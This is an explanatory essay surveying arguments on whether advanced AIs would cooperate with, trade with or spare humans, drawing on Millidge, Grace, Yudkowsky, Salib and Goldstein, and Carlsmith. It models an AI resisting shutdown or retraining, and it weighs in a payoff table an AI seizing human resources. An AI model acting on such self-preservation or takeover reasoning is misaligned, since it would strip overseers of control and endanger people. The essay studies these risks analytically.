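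The list overlaps heavily with Vendrov's, and Millidge describes several ways AIs might fail to meet its conditions. Two AIs that each care about a single thing, such as paperclips or staplers, would have less to trade than people with many wants. AIs that could merge might stop being separate parties. An AI with enough computing power could work out in each case whether to defect, and would never need a rule against it. If AIs could read each other's minds, defection might become impossible. They would then cooperate more, but many of the values that evolved to deter defection could disappear.

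The most important risk is a large gap in power. Millidge distinguishes an agent that is more powerful than any other agent from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest AI has a power of 30 and five others have 20 each. The strongest could dominate any one of the others, but together they have 100 and can restrain it. If its power rose above 100, the others could no longer stop it, even if they all acted together.

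### Would the coalition include humans?

If humanity joined the other five in this example with a power of 5, its help would be unnecessary against an AI with a power of 30. Against one with a power of 102, the five would lose without humans and win with them, so humans would be valuable allies. Against one with 110, the five would lose either way. Humans would therefore make the difference only if the strongest AI's power were between 100 and 105, and this range would be narrower if humans were weaker.

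Readers of the talk raised the same problem. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and make agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another noted that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs doesn't have to involve humans, and claimed only that competition can produce goodness.

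A third reader doubted that such cooperation would be worth much even to those taking part. People who cooperate because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, and people who cooperate out of habit will soon notice the change and stop too. Only agents that care about each other for each other's sake would continue. If this is right, a coalition that protected humans because they were useful would stop protecting them once they were not.

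Millidge's own suggestions depend less on humans being useful to AIs. If developers give many AIs values that are at least partly good for people, those AIs could unite against one that threatens people, even if they disagree about much else. This assumes that developers have already had some success in making AIs care about humans. The conditions for cooperation then increase the protection people get from that success. Millidge also hopes that brain–computer interfaces will let people communicate quickly enough to take part in a society of AIs.

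### Why people don't trade with ants

If AIs gain enough by trading with humans, they may leave humans in peace even without caring about them. A common objection is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this is because people can't tell ants what they want or offer to pay for it. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A colony of a million eats about 2 kg of food a day, or roughly $3 worth if fed sugar, and Grace estimates that for $5 a day it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. People can't get this work by force, since killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

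AIs can talk to people, so an inability to communicate won't prevent trade between them. Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans can at some point, and that humans will then be less useful to AIs than ants would be to us if they could talk. But this may happen well after AIs become powerful. Even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. This offer gives people little protection, though, because it is worth no more to the AI than the trouble of removing them, and they would have to give up whatever place the AI wanted.

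### What comparative advantage leaves out

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's argument but denies that it protects anyone, because the argument assumes that both sides' workers go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after cars appeared, but that work wasn't always worth enough to pay for their hay.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI that didn't care about people would have reason to leave them their land and sunlight only if they could use these to produce more of what it wants than it could produce itself. It would be surprising if they could. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but the small size of that share wouldn't give the AI a reason to give it up. Yudkowsky compares expecting it to do so with expecting Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, to give a stranger $77. If the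 stranger offers a cookie in return, the trade makes sense for Arnault only if he can't buy one for less elsewhere.

Trade and seizure can also go together. *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that European colonists traded with Native Americans but still took their land.

Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Grace mainly discusses work, which is hard to take by force, while Yudkowsky discusses land and energy, which an AI could use without people. People who depend on selling their work are therefore safe only if that work is worth more to the AI than all the resources they need to live.

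Trade may not pay people enough to live on, even if nobody robs them. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory of comparative advantage predicts that both sides gain, but not how they divide the gain. If an AI can do an hour of human work for ten cents, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents to do it. Wages could stay higher if computing power were so scarce that AIs were used only for more valuable work, but they would fall as computing power became cheaper.

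### Could legal rights for AI keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. The law treats an AI system as its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act quickly. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means trying to disempower or destroy the other side.

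Threatening the AI with further penalties would deter it very little, because it already expects its developer to shut it down. A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve the problem either. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts could then enforce billions of small exchanges between humans and AIs, such as a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Each side would lose all future exchanges by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence. Courts still could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

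This turns a single conflict into a repeated game, but one in which a player can still eliminate the other. Whether trade keeps the peace depends on how its value compares with the value of seizure, minus the cost and risk of trying. Let t be what the AI gains from trade in each round, and v what it would gain in each round from everything it could seize. An attack uses up k and fails with probability q, in which case the AI gains nothing more from humans and also loses L, such as its property or its dealings with others. Trade is better for the AI if

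t/(1 − δ) > (1 − q)v/(1 − δ) − k − qL.

The table gives some examples. The AI gains 5 per round from trade and would lose 50 if an attack failed.

| Situation | δ | v | q | k | Total from trade | Total from seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sides are nearly equal | 0.8 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Nearly equal, with a longer future | 0.9 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| The AI is much stronger | 0.8 | 40 | 5% | 5 | 25 | 182.5 |
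| Much stronger, but others would defend humans | 0.8 | 40 | 80% | 5 | 25 | −5 |

Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run returns from trade to become astronomical, but seized resources would also keep yielding returns. The second row shows that a longer future can make seizure more attractive, as it did in McBride and Skaperdas's model of armed rivals. A longer future favours trade only if trade brings more per round than an attack would be expected to bring.

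As the AI becomes more capable, v rises because the AI can make better use of what it takes, while q and k fall because humans can't resist as well. The risk of losing its own property then does little to restrain the AI. In the third row, it would have to lose more than 3,200 from a failed attack, instead of 50, before trade became the better choice. In the last row, the same AI prefers trade because others would probably stop an attack. Legal rights could therefore help most while the two sides are fairly equal. Once the AI is much stronger, humans would depend on whoever could still enforce the law.

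Salib and Goldstein don't consider these rights a complete solution. They argue that human work may keep its value longer than many people expect, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. They also consider the danger that AIs would use their contracts to gain power, and conclude that where the rights have any effect, the expected effect is beneficial.

Hendrycks, by contrast, advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread. Which position is better depends partly on whether people can reliably shut down or retrain a harmful AI. If they can, giving up that power would weaken one of their few advantages, but if they can't, threatening to shut down or retrain the AI may only give it a reason to strike first.

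Both sides may also misjudge the odds. Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's theory of war to humans and AIs, and argues that the usual causes of failed bargaining are especially likely between them. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't easily see how the systems work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. Shifts in power could also make agreements hard to keep. Avoiding war wouldn't guarantee humans a good deal. If a settlement matched each side's strength, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts for rational rivals, humans with a 5% chance of winning would get about 5% of what was at stake.

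### Kindness as insurance

Another argument for sparing humans, found in online debates about AI alignment, applies even if humans have nothing to offer. However strong an AI becomes, it may later meet something stronger, perhaps from another civilisation. If strong agents spare those who have spared the weak, the AI can protect itself by treating humans well. The agents don't need to have met beforehand, as long as each can work out that the others would follow the same rule.

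Such insurance might require very little. If leaving the Earth its sunlight takes one part in 2.2 billion of an AI's income, then a one-in-a-billion chance of otherwise losing everything would justify doing so. Keeping people alive would take even less. Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

However, although the Earth's resources are a tiny part of the Sun's output, they are nearly everything an AI starting out on Earth would have. Sparing them could slow its growth just when speed mattered most. An AI that ignored the threat of unseen strangers might then outgrow one that took it seriously. One critic compares this to lions that hear about dragons but see no sign of them, and argues that the lions that don't believe in dragons eat more gazelles and have more cubs.

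The argument also depends on the stronger agent keeping its side of the bargain. If everyone knows which agent is strongest, that agent has nobody to fear, so it gains nothing by rewarding the second strongest for its kindness. The second strongest therefore gains nothing by being kind to the third, and so on down to humans. The same problem arises in repeated games with a known last round, and uncertainty helps in the same way. If no agent can be sure it is the strongest, each still has some reason to be kind.

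The argument that an AI should treat humans well in case it later meets a stronger agent is weak if that chance is very small, because very small chances can be used to justify almost anything. A stronger agent might reward kindness to the weak, or it might prefer allies that had wasted nothing on them. An AI has no evidence about either, and would need some reason to think the first was more likely. The argument is more convincing when stronger agents are likely to appear and can check how an AI has behaved. That could happen on Earth if each generation of AI systems were followed a year later by a more capable one that cared how the older systems had treated people.

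### Can good values compete?

In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the future of human work from the future of human values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but serves the parents' values. AIs might likewise do all the work on behalf of people. Carlsmith is confident that AIs will eventually outcompete human workers at almost everything, but thinks human values might survive if AIs serve them.

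Some kinds of competition leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race or a rush to colonise space that uses up much of what the colonists wanted. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about avoiding these, because all sides, even bitter rivals, would prefer an agreement, and better technology may help them keep one.

The harder problem is that some values may give an agent an advantage in competing for resources. AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then use those resources differently. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that only wants to expand and consume as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what it wanted to use. It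 couldn't bargain with the locust either, because the locust wants to burn the galaxy.

Less extreme agents could gain similar advantages from being willing to lie or steal, or from acting without stopping to reflect. Carlsmith also points out that an agent that cares about humans has to protect their fragile bodies, which its rivals could threaten. Caring about people might therefore put an agent at a competitive disadvantage.

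How much this matters depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. One reader of the talk thought defence had about an 80% chance of being easier in space, so leaving locusts alone would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith was less willing to rely on defence having the advantage. He also doubted that cooperation among locusts would help outsiders, since people often aren't nice to the weak.

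Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to prevent locust-like agents from arising or growing, even though such limits risk tyranny or stagnation. An authority able to enforce them everywhere would have to be stronger than everyone else, so nobody outside it could restrain it. Unless its members could keep each other in check, humans would have to rely on its goodwill.
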